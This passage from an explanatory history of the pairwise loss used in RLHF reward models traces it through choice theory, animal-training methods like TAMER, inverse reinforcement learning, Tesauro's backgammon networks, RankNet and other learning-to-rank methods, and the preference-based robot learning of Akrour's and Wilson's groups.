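This is exactly the logistic function. If v is proportional to the difference in value, it gives the link used in RLHF. For example, the probability is 0.731 when v is 0.5 and a and s are both 1. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) extends the idea to more than two options and describes a decision process that brains could carry out and that produces approximately softmax choices. This is a more satisfying foundation for the formula than Bradley and Terry's appeal to convenience, but it came later, and Christiano's team did not rely on anything like it.

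### Animal training and the word "reward"

RLHF does owe part of its vocabulary to research on animal learning. Lambert and colleagues trace the term "reward" to the study of operant conditioning, in which animals learn from the consequences of what they do, and to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that has satisfying results. "Reinforcement" passed from psychology to engineering in the 1960s. The law of effect describes how rewards change behaviour, so it is a fair ancestor of the part of RLHF in which an agent learns from its reward, but it does not explain how to find a reward that nobody has written down.

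Brad Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, published in 2009, has a more specific and well-documented link to animal training. A person watches an agent, such as one playing Tetris, and signals approval or disapproval of what it does. Knox and Stone present this as shaping, the animal trainer's technique of rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. They discuss clicker training, in which the trainer first teaches an animal to associate a click with food and can then use the click as a reward. They also cite earlier researchers who had trained a robotic dog and a simulated one in this way.

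*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the method assumes the trainer has an internal function H that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each situation. The agent learns to predict H by supervised learning and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In a later version with a deep network, the agent played better than its trainers, so people don't have to be good at a task to teach it.

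TAMER thus anticipated one important part of RLHF, a learned model of human judgement that can stand in for the human. But it learns from feedback on single actions rather than comparisons between them. If the trainer approves of an action for which the model predicted 0.4, the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and training moves the prediction towards 1. The error doesn't include a second action's score, so there is no difference for a logistic link to convert into a probability.

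Researchers also disagree about what the trainer's signal means. Zhang's team presents it as a reward, while Kaufmann and colleagues say that in TAMER it is a sample of the optimal action-value, which includes everything the action leads to later. A method called COACH uses a third interpretation, that trainers judge an action against how the agent usually behaves. Zhang's team notes that this would explain why people praise the same action less once the agent has mastered it. Christiano's team avoided the question by asking for comparisons.

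Knox later worked on the choice formula himself. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), written with Stone and others, credits it to economics and psychology, not to the training of animals. Its main proposal changes what goes into the formula but keeps the logistic link. Suppose an agent could collect a total of 10 from its starting point. In clip A it collects 2 but ends where it can collect only 3 more, and in clip B it collects nothing but can still collect all 10. The 2017 formula compares the rewards within the clips and gives A a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. The alternative also adds the reward the agent can still collect at the end of each clip and subtracts what it could collect at the start. That makes the totals −5 and 0, so A's probability falls below 0.01.

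The 2017 paper cites TAMER as earlier work on learning from human feedback. Animal training therefore has a documented link to the 2017 paper through TAMER, but the pairwise loss did not come from this line of work.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its bees

The best evidence for a debt to neuroscience is an older paper, "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote partly to help understand animals. They mention a model of foraging bees in which Read Montague and colleagues, who worked in computational neuroscience, assumed that a bee's reward depends only on the nectar in a flower. Ng and Russell objected that a real bee may also care about flying time, wind and predators, and that scientists should discover such trade-offs from behaviour instead of assuming them.

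Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning goes from behaviour to a hidden reward, and a neuroscience paper by Montague's team helped to prompt it by supplying the example that Ng and Russell wanted to improve on. Christiano's team cites Ng and Russell, but to explain why inverse reinforcement learning would not suit its problem: the method needs demonstrations, and the backflip is hard to demonstrate. Ng and Russell's algorithms also have no choice probabilities, because they assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

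Later researchers dropped that assumption. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, allowed for demonstrators who usually do well but sometimes make mistakes. Bıyık's team gives the resulting model as

P(trajectory) proportional to e^(β × total reward).

Roboticists call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational, after Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution of particle energies has the same form. A person with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake. Bıyık's team sets β at 0.02 for demonstrations, which makes a trajectory with one extra unit of reward only 2 per cent more likely than its rival. In the pairwise loss β is in effect 1, and the network can offset any other value by rescaling its scores.

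If the person can choose only between two clips and β is 1, this model becomes the 2017 formula. A researcher who knew Ziebart's work would have had to change only the number of options, which makes that work a serious candidate for the formula's source, perhaps a better one than Bradley and Terry. But the 2017 paper mentions no work on inverse reinforcement learning where it presents the formula, and elsewhere it discusses the field only in connection with demonstrations. A link between the two methods is documented, but the only evidence that the loss came by this route is the shared formula.

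### Noisily rational agents

Cognitive scientists used the same kind of agent to study how people understand one another. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked which of several goals it was heading for. Their model assumes that observers treat the figure as roughly rational and infer its goal from its path.

If a figure is equally likely to want goal A or goal B, and it steps left with probability 0.731 when it wants A and 0.269 when it wants B, an observer who sees one step left should believe in A with probability 0.731. After two steps left, the probability is 0.731² / (0.731² + 0.269²), or 0.881. The model's answers were very close to people's. Baker's team inferred what somebody wants from noisy choices, as RLHF does, but the goals came from a short list and the purpose was to explain how observers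 make such inferences.

The softmax agent became a routine tool in later work of this kind. In an example from *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021), two people choose where to spend the evening. A perfectly rational agent would always go to the better bar, so it can't represent Alice if she goes to the first bar 55 per cent of the time. A softmax agent would go there at that rate if the first bar's reward were 0.2 higher than the second's.

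Christiano's team had contact with this tradition. The team thanks Owain Evans and Pedro Ortega, among others, for reading drafts. Evans had published a paper in 2016 with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on inferring people's preferences from choices that are noisy, biased or badly informed. Ortega's theory of decisions under limited computing power leads to the same exponential form. These connections make it more plausible that the name "Luce-Shephard" reached the team from computational cognitive science, but they don't show where the equation came from, since a draft normally contains its equations before anyone else reads it. A reader might have suggested whom to cite for the formula, but the acknowledgments contain no evidence of this.

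The different traditions came together in print only in 2020, when Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan published *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, including corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off. In a comparison the set contains two trajectories, and in a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done. If one trajectory has a total reward of 1.1 and every other has 0.1, a person with β at 1 will pick the best of two 73 per cent of the time, but the best of a hundred less than 3 per cent of the time. Their references list Luce's book and work in cognitive science alongside the 2017 paper. But they were organizing methods that already existed, so their account of the pairwise loss is retrospective and doesn't show that the earlier work drew on the unified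 theory.

Researchers have since combined the two vocabularies. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) assumes that people choose in "Boltzmann-rational accordance" with their rewards and formalizes this with the Bradley-Terry model. For pairs the mathematics is the same, but "Boltzmann-rational" adds the assumption that the chooser is pursuing a fixed reward and occasionally slips. Bradley and Terry's model made no claim about what their tasters were trying to achieve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) objects that people do not behave like this when they give feedback. Hunger, mistaken beliefs and cognitive biases also affect their choices, so the fitted function reflects a person's state of mind at the time as well as their preferences.

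## Training a scoring function on pairs

A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared with anything, because the agent in training keeps producing new ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts RLHF with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for fitting one strength per chatbot, as Zermelo did for chess players. In RLHF each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so 10,000 answers give only 5,000 comparisons. Fitting a separate score for each of N answers would take on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 92,000 in this case.

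The solution is to make the score a function of an item's features, so that comparing one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Statisticians had this idea fairly early. Sun and colleagues cite Springall, who in 1973 made an item's score a weighted sum of its features, and a 1993 version that used flexible curves. In McFadden's work, travellers' utilities also depended on features, such as cost and time. An analyst normally chooses a modest number of features for such models in advance, whereas a reward model learns its own features from text or images by slightly adjusting a large number of weights after each batch of pairs. This part of RLHF comes from machine learning, where researchers first tried it on board games.

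### Checkers and backgammon

By the 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn from the moves experts chose. For each feature of a position, Samuel counted how often a rejected move gave the feature a lower value than the expert's move did (L) and how often it gave a higher one (H). He used (L − H) / (L + H) as the feature's weight. A feature that was lower for 80 rejected moves and higher for 20 would get a weight of 0.6. With these weights, the program could score any position, including ones no expert had discussed.

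In the late 1980s, Paul Utgoff and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts expressed such choices as preference predicates, statements that one state of a game or puzzle is better than another. If the score of a state x is w · F(x), where F(x) is its list of features and w the list of weights, then an expert who prefers state C to state B tells us that

w · (F(C) − F(B)) > 0.

Only the weights w are unknown here, so each choice constrains them, and the program corrects them whenever they violate a constraint. Utgoff thought this was easier than learning the true value of every state, because any scoring function that orders the states correctly will do, and there are infinitely many of them.

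*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1989) used comparisons to train neural networks for backgammon. Tesauro had earlier trained a network to score single moves, which required an expert to put a number on each one. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, most of them not worth considering, and Tesauro thought that experts do not judge in absolute scores anyway. It is much easier to record an expert's play, where each chosen move counts as better than every alternative the expert passed over. Christiano made much the same complaint about ratings in his blog post over 25 years later.

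Tesauro's network takes two board positions, a and b, and its output should be 1 if a is better and 0 if b is. An ordinary network trained this way can contradict itself. It might prefer a when a is on the left and b when they change places, or it might produce circular preferences. Tesauro prevented both with the design of the network:

1. Each position goes through its own half of the network, and the halves meet only at the output. Each half therefore reduces its position to a single number, V.
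2. The halves have identical weights, so a position gets the same number on either side.
3. The final connections have equal strength and opposite signs, so the output depends only on V(a) − V(b).

With a logistic output unit, which was standard at the time, the output is σ(V(a) − V(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry model in its difference form, which Tesauro reached while looking for a way to keep a network's comparisons consistent. His seven references cover backgammon, neural networks and expert systems, but not choice theory or the statistics of paired comparisons. He also saw that either half of the trained network was useful alone because it could evaluate a single position, and a reward model is this kind of half-network.

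The remaining difference was probably the loss. Tesauro trained with standard back-propagation, which in 1989 usually meant minimizing the squared error, here (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the expert's choice. When the network scores the wrong position 3 points higher, the gradient of the squared error is only 0.086, compared with 0.953 for the pairwise loss. A network trained on squared error therefore learns little from its worst mistakes. A year earlier, Eric Baum and Frank Wilczek had proposed training networks on the logarithm of the probability instead. Combining the two papers would have produced the loss now used in RLHF.

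Tesauro took his training data from 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network agreed with his choice of move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the old one, although it had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It was about six points better in two of the other four categories and nearly the same in the other two. Full systems built from the new networks won 64 per cent of their games against a commercial program, up from 59, and about 42 per cent against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35. He acknowledged that some of the improvement may have come from removing errors in the old training signal. Extra layers did not help, so his best network was a weighted sum of features, like Utgoff's, passed through a logistic curve.

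Tesauro's better-known program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. He designed it partly to compare that method with training on expert examples, as he explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. Backgammon programs can do without an expert's preferences because the rules determine who has won. No such rules determine whether a summary or a backflip is good, so RLHF still depends on human preferences.

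### Ranking without probabilities

Search engines gave researchers a commercial reason to train scorers on pairs. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, worked with items that belong to ordered grades, such as irrelevant, partly relevant and relevant. Their method gives each item a utility, a single number, and classifies pairs of items by which one has the higher grade. It is a type of support vector machine, a classifier designed to leave a wide margin between two classes. In a test on information retrieval with more than two grades, it did better than support vector machines that predicted each item's grade directly.

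In *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data*, Joachims (2002) trained a ranking support vector machine on preferences inferred from clicks. After training on a couple of hundred examples, his search engine ranked results better than Google for the group of users it had learned from.

RankBoost, which Yoav Freund and colleagues described in 2003, combines many simple scoring rules. After adding each rule, it gives more weight to the pairs that the combined score still puts in the wrong order.

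The three losses below depend on the same quantity, the score of the better item minus the score of the worse one:

| Difference in scores, z | Ranking support vector machine: max(0, 1 − z) | RankBoost: e^(−z) | Pairwise loss in RLHF: log(1 + e^(−z)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.000 | 20.086 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

The support vector machine ignores a pair once the better item's score is higher by at least 1. RankBoost penalizes large mistakes so heavily that one mislabelled pair can affect training more than a dozen correct ones. But all three methods train a scorer that can rank new items, and the support vector machine and RankBoost do so without assigning a probability to which item a person will choose.

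### RankNet

RankNet adds the probability. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, built it at Microsoft to order web pages. A neural network f takes the features of a page for a given query and outputs a number. For pages i and j, let o = f(x_i) − f(x_j). The network's probability that i should rank above j is

P = e^o / (1 + e^o),

which is σ(o). If T is the target probability, the cost is the cross-entropy

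C = −T log P − (1 − T) log(1 − P).

Since log P = o − log(1 + e^o) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + e^o), this becomes

C = −T × o + log(1 + e^o).

If page i certainly belongs above page j, T is 1, and

C = −o + log(1 + e^o) = log(e^(−o)) + log(1 + e^o) = log(1 + e^(−o)) = −log σ(o).

That is the loss in RLHF, and every part has its counterpart:

| RankNet | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Features of a page for one query | A question with one answer |
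| Output of the network, f(x) | Score from the reward model, r |
| o, the difference of two outputs | r_chosen − r_rejected |
| T = 1 | The person chose the first answer |
| T = 0.5 | The person called it a tie |
| log(1 + e^(−o)) | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) |

The RankNet cost also matches the 2017 paper's loss for ties. With T at 0.5 and o at 1, the RankNet cost is −0.5 + log(1 + e), or 0.813, the same as the 2017 loss for two clips that a person calls equal and the network scores one point apart. For pairs with a known order, Burges (2010) gives the simplified form in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, with one extra constant that sets how steep the curve is. Setting that constant to 1 gives the RLHF loss exactly.

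The team tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 pages. Every page had 569 features, and people had rated some pages from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query. The training set contained nearly 3.5 million pairs. The team measured success by NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and gives more weight to highly rated pages and to those near the top. A page rated 5 counts 31 times as much as a page rated 1 in the same position.

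| Method | NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank with squared features | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| PRank, averaged over many copies | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |

PRank and RankProp both learn from one page at a time. The fairest test of the pairwise loss compares RankProp with the one-layer RankNet, since both are single-layer networks. RankNet scored 0.017 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.01 on each score. The scores look low partly because only about 1 per cent of the test pages had ratings, so a good page without a rating counted as a mistake.

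Raters in this experiment graded each page individually rather than comparing pages, and the team turned the grades into pairs because a search engine only needs the order. Predicting the grades as well would have meant solving what they called "an unnecessarily hard problem". RankNet's probabilities therefore did not describe how a person chooses. The target probabilities were all 1 or 0, and the logistic curve made the cost smooth enough for gradient descent. Burges and colleagues mentioned that one could measure the target probabilities by asking several people to compare each pair, which would have brought RankNet very close to RLHF.

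### Where RankNet got the curve

Burges and colleagues cite Baum and Wilczek's neural-network paper for the logistic function. In his later overview, Burges cites the same paper and calls the curve "a known device in neural network training". The overview's twelve references do not include Bradley and Terry.

The original paper mentions Bradley and Terry at the end of its section on the cost, but not as a source. It mentions them alongside a 1998 paper by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani on combining classifiers, describes a model in which each item has an underlying probability, and rejects that assumption as "overly restrictive". Its counterexample is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C. Under the model, A is certain to beat B only if B's underlying probability is zero, and then B can't be certain to beat any other item.

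The objection is correct, but it applies only to complete certainty, which RankNet cannot reach with finite scores either. Burges and colleagues also note that the strengths could be made proportional to the exponentials of the network's outputs. Doing so turns RankNet's formula into Bradley and Terry's for every probability between 0 and 1. They also prove that the probabilities for neighbouring items in a list determine all the others. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, the odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, so A beats C with probability 0.69. Luce's axiom has the same consequence, but they do not cite Luce.

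RankNet's link function thus has a documented source in neural-network research. The team knew of Bradley and Terry's model and presented its own as something different. The RankNet paper doesn't cite Tesauro, although RankNet passes two items through the same network and subtracts the results, as he did. It cites a network that compared signatures for that design instead. The paired network therefore looks like an independent reinvention within machine learning, sixteen years after Tesauro's.

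### Two more versions

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani presented another way of learning from pairs at the Bonn conference where RankNet was presented. Their method uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. It models choices with Thurstone's Case V, which uses the normal curve, but replaces the separate scale value for each item with a function of the item's features. The method also estimates how uncertain each score is, which helps in deciding what to ask next. But the computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as long.

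The documented connection between this method and RLHF is weak. Christiano and colleagues cite an animation tool as an example of optimizing with human preferences, and that tool used a model of this kind to learn what its users liked. They may have learned of the method this way, but the tool used the normal curve, so it is unlikely to be the source of their loss.

Steffen Rendle and colleagues reached the logistic version again in 2009 with Bayesian personalized ranking, a way of training systems that recommend products. Shops know what customers bought but not what they disliked. Rendle's team assumed that a customer prefers each item he or she bought to each item he or she did not. For customer u, bought item i and unbought item j, the method minimizes

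−log σ(s_ui − s_uj),

plus a penalty on large weights, where s_ui is the score of item i for customer u. The penalty is the Bayesian part, because it corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are small. Apart from the penalty and the separate scores for each customer, this is the RLHF loss, although the customers never saw the two items side by side. In the best-known version, every customer and every item has its own short list of learned numbers, so the system cannot score a product that has just arrived. The loss also works with scorers that use a product's description, which can.

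### Reinvention or common knowledge

The 2017 paper uses the same loss as RankNet but cites nothing from learning to rank. Christiano's team may have reinvented it, which would have been easy once every clip had a total reward. Their choice of loss also suggests that they didn't take it from the ranking literature, which had newer methods by 2017. Two of these, LambdaRank and LambdaMART, multiply RankNet's gradient for each pair by the change in NDCG from swapping the two pages, so that a mistake at the top of the list matters more than one further down. This is limited evidence, though, because the team compared clips two at a time and had no ranked list to weight this way.

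Alternatively, training a scorer on pairs may have been so familiar by 2017 that nobody thought it needed a citation. In *RankNet*, a Microsoft retrospective, Burges recalls that the search team's previous system needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranker, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine. The ranking algorithms in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, descend from RankNet. In 2015 the original RankNet paper won a prize for the most influential work presented at its conference ten years earlier. Joachims's paper won a similar prize, and textbooks had taken up his method by then, according to a 2015 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. XGBoost, a popular machine-learning library, bases its default ranking method on LambdaMART.

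The early preprint supports this explanation more directly. In it, the team called their formula a standard assumption in preference learning, which suggests they didn't think they had invented it. Some of the earlier work they cited on learning rewards from preferences, which they had evidently read with care, also used ranking methods. Thore Graepel, who helped develop the ranking support vector machine, was at DeepMind by 2016, as were three of the 2017 paper's six authors. But DeepMind employed hundreds of people, and there is no evidence that he and they discussed ranking methods.

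Common knowledge is the more likely explanation. Given those references, it's hard to believe that six machine-learning researchers had never come across a scorer trained on pairs. But they could have met the idea in recommendation, in game programs or in a lecture, so the source wasn't necessarily RankNet. Without a citation or a recollection that names RankNet, the evidence doesn't show that RLHF took its loss from web search.

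### Reward models without a choice model

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry formula. If developers use the model only to pick the best of several answers, it just has to put them in the right order. Any transformation of the scores that preserves the order gives the same pick. Utgoff had made the same point about game positions, but Sun's team uses it to develop a different training method.

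Their alternative is to split up the pairs. Every answer that somebody chose gets the label 1, every rejected answer gets the label 0, and an ordinary classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's output before its final conversion to a probability, which statisticians call the logit, then serves as the score. For a chosen answer with a score of 1.2 and a rejected one with 0.2, the usual logistic loss for the classifier is

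−log σ(1.2) − log(1 − σ(0.2)) = 0.263 + 0.798 = 1.061.

Adding 10 to both scores raises the classifier's loss to about 10.2 but leaves the pairwise loss at 0.313. The classifier keeps the logistic curve but drops the subtraction of one score from the other, which is the part of the formula that describes a choice between two things.

The team tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two public datasets of questions. Existing reward models stood in for human judges, and the team varied their error rate from about 5 to 38 per cent of labels. The scorers worked on numerical summaries of the answers. They were small networks, though the team also tried decision trees for the classifier. To test a scorer, the team had it pick the best of 500 answers and checked how highly the original reward model rated that pick.

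The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry version did better when less than 10 per cent were wrong. In the experiments on label quality, the simulated judges preferred the better answer with a probability that was a logistic function of the difference in rewards, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A false assumption about how the judges chose therefore can't explain why the standard method did worse than the cruder classifiers. The reason must have had more to do with how well each method copes with limited and noisy data.

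The test used simulated judges, and the results may differ with people, whose mistakes may follow other patterns. It also trained only small scorers on fixed summaries, while developers usually train the whole language model on the comparisons. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) compared preference learning with direct classification and with a Bradley–Terry model on the same features. They found that performance depended critically on exactly how preference learning was applied, which suggests some caution about general conclusions.

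Sun and colleagues also asked their judges to compare answers to different questions, though the usual practice is to compare only answers to the same question. This improved the scorers, especially when the two answers to a single question were of similar quality. Comparing answers across questions makes sense only if the scorer computes its score from an answer's content, because a tournament would never match such answers against each other.

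Their paper also shows, in a small way, how the formula's history changes as people retell it. They trace its use in RLHF to the "Luce-Shephard choice rule", citing the 2017 paper, which misspells Shepard's name the same way. They also write that Bradley and Terry originally aimed to rank sports teams, though Bradley's examples are taste tests.

The argument from order holds when developers pick the best of several answers, but not always for reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score. An average depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one version of a chatbot always gives answers worth 1, while another gives answers worth 0 and 3 equally often. The second version is better, because its answers are worth 1.5 on average. A scorer that scores these answers 0, 1 and 1.5 instead of 0, 1 and 3 has the order right, but the second version's average score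 is then only 0.75, so training would favour the first.

The model of choice does matter here, because the link function determines the spacing between scores. On the logistic curve, an answer that beats a rival in 95.3 per cent of comparisons is three times as far ahead as one that does so in 73.1 per cent, but on Thurstone's normal curve the ratio is only about 2.7.

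## Treating the fitted score as a reward for behaviour

A search engine scores each page once and then sorts the pages, but a reinforcement learning algorithm normally needs a reward for each of the many small steps a robot takes. A person who watches a clip of the robot gives a single verdict on the whole clip. The method therefore has to relate that verdict to rewards for the individual steps, so that an agent can train on them. Christiano and colleagues say they follow Riad Akrour's group in Paris and Aaron Wilson's in Oregon for this part of the method. The two groups' papers, and the works they cite, show where several pieces of the method came from and suggest an origin for the odd name "Luce-Shephard".

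### One choice, many rewards

Christiano's team adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, so every step counts equally. In the example of two three-step clips with totals of 1.1 and 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is −0.269 in the chosen clip and +0.269 in the other. Training therefore pushes all three rewards in the chosen clip up equally hard, even if the person liked only the second step.

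Further comparisons can separate the rewards of individual steps. Suppose people prefer a clip of a robot jumping and then stumbling to a clip of it standing still, but prefer the standing clip to one of it stumbling and then standing still. If standing still has a reward of zero, stumbling must have a negative reward, and jumping must have a positive reward large enough to outweigh the stumble. Training a network to identify which moments people liked takes many overlapping clips like these.

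A plain sum also assumes that the person is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. The team notes this assumption and says that giving later steps less weight would also have been reasonable.

### Ranking whole runs

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), had swarms of small robots in mind. It is hard to write a reward for one member of a swarm when the goal concerns the whole swarm, and an expert can't easily demonstrate the right behaviour either. But an expert can watch what the robots do and say whether it is an improvement. The method repeats four steps:

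1. The robot carries out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from start to finish.
2. The expert ranks this run among all the earlier ones.
3. A program fits a score to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies by itself, using the score to judge them, and shows the expert the most promising one.

The fourth step already contains the main idea of a reward model. In one experiment, the robot ran ten rounds of seven candidate policies between questions, so it used the fitted score to evaluate 70 runs for every one the expert saw.

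A clustering program groups similar readings from the robot's sensors and motors into states, and describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each state. The run's score is a weighted sum of these shares. If a robot spends 6 of 10 steps in a state with a weight of 0.5 and the other 4 in a state with a weight of −0.2, its run scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. Adding up the weights step by step gives 2.2, which is the same score once divided by the 10 steps. A score for the whole run is therefore also a sum of rewards for its steps. Akrour and colleagues recognized this, and write that the weights provide some valuation of the states.

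They fitted the weights with a ranking support vector machine, using Thorsten Joachims's software, and they name learning to rank as one of their two inspirations. Ten ranked runs make 45 ordered pairs, and the program looks for weights that score the better run in each pair at least 1 higher than the other. The method doesn't assign probabilities to the expert's answers, so it has no link function.

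The team tested the method in a robot simulator, with programs acting as the expert. In a maze, the robot reached its target after showing 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences without a fitted score. The advantage was about tenfold when two robots had to explore an arena together. On a small grid, however, a search for new behaviour found the best route sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 30. The fitted score also brought no advantage when the team fitted it to the 121 numbers that defined the robot's controller instead of to the robot's behaviour.

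Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced each query to the yes-or-no question of whether a run was better than the best one so far. They kept the ranking support vector machine and changed how the robot decided which run to show next. One task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the other, the program chose a patient's drug dose each month for a year, to limit both tumour size and the toxicity of the treatment. *APRIL* took about 15 comparisons to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration and needed two rounds for the cancer task and about seven for the car.

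The 2012 paper also sets out how a reward for states and a score for runs correspond in inverse reinforcement learning. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, w the list of weights, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less, then

sum over steps h of γ^h × (w · φ(s_h)) = w · (sum over steps h of γ^h × φ(s_h)).

The left side is a total of rewards, and the right side is a score for the whole run. For the linear scores that the group used, moving from ranking runs to rewarding states therefore only requires rearranging a sum. Akrour and colleagues compare their method closely with a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that uses inverse reinforcement learning in this way. The contribution of inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF is therefore better documented than the 2017 paper alone suggests, though only for summed rewards and not for the logistic curve.

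### Short clips and a target policy

The short clips came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in Oregon. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they objected that Akrour's expert had to watch runs long enough to represent a whole policy. Their expert compares two short clips that begin in the same state and picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps. In a bicycle simulation with very short time steps, they lasted 300 steps, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

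Wilson's team assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind. Let d_i be the expected distance between clip i and what the target policy would have done from the same starting state, adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. The expert then prefers clip i to clip j with probability

P(i over j) = Φ((d_j − d_i) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. With σ at 1, as in the experiments, a clip at distance 1.5 beats one at distance 2.5 with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

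Wilson and colleagues' method starts with a probability distribution over possible target policies, updates it by Bayes's rule after each answer, and picks the most probable policy from a large random sample. It uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Christiano's team describes the distance to the target as Wilson's reward function, which is a fair translation, but Wilson and colleagues used "reward" only for the benchmark scores they hid from the learner. In 2017, Christiano's team kept Wilson's form of query but changed nearly everything about how the answers were used.

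The method learned all four test tasks: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. For the handstand it needed only about 25 comparisons, even when it chose them at random. The expert was again a program, and its errors followed the pattern that the method assumed, which must have made learning easier.

### The score becomes a reward

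The closest predecessor of the 2017 method is the third paper from Paris. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) again asked for a comparison between the latest run and the best so far, and fitted a weighted sum of features. This time, in some of the tasks, they passed the fitted weights to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. On a grid of 25 squares they used policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the expected future reward from each square and improving the choice of moves. Policy iteration needs a reward for each state, which the fitted weights now supplied.

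The grid task took about 30 comparisons. Balancing a pole took two, compared with about 15 for Wilson's method, and the bicycle task took 15, compared with about 20. The team also taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when they divided its movements into 13 states and 24 when they used 20 states. The bicycle task was an early warning about training on a fitted score, because a reinforcement learning algorithm that had worked for the pole could not find a decent controller for the bicycle in preliminary tests. The team blamed the way the algorithm approximated future rewards and used a general search method instead.

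The 2014 paper also models mistakes. If the latest run leads the best one by z in true utility, the user prefers it with probability

(δ + z) / (2δ) for z between −δ and δ,

and with probability 0 below that range and 1 above it. With δ = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives 75 per cent. Because the computer doesn't know how careful the user is, it treats every δ between 0 and some limit M as equally likely and averages over them:

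P = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M / |z|)).

With M at 1, a lead of 0.5 in utility now gives the user about a 92 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Akrour and colleagues preferred this model because M is easy to interpret as the difference in utility above which the user makes no mistakes. Christiano's team instead assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, however large the difference in utility.

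In simulations on the grid, overestimating how often the user would make mistakes slowed the computer's learning, and it went on showing poor runs. Poor runs are harder to tell apart, so the simulated user made more mistakes.

### One step further back

None of these four papers used the logistic formula:

| Work | What the judge compares | Probability of an answer | Source of the answer model or learner | What happens to the score |
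|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | A whole run with all earlier runs | None | Joachims's ranking support vector machine | Evolutionary search |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run with the best so far | None | Joachims's ranking support vector machine | Policy search |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips from the same start | Normal curve | Chu and Ghahramani | Not used as a reward |
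| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | A whole run with the best so far | Straight line between two limits | Their own | Reinforcement learning or general search |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two short clips, usually from different starts | Logistic curve | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard (as cited) | Deep reinforcement learning |

Learning to rank is therefore a documented ancestor of RLHF, although the 2017 paper cites nothing from that field. Akrour's group borrowed its learner from Joachims, and Christiano's team says that it follows Akrour's group. RLHF inherited the plan of fitting a score to ordered pairs this way, but not its pairwise loss, since the ranking support vector machine uses a different one.

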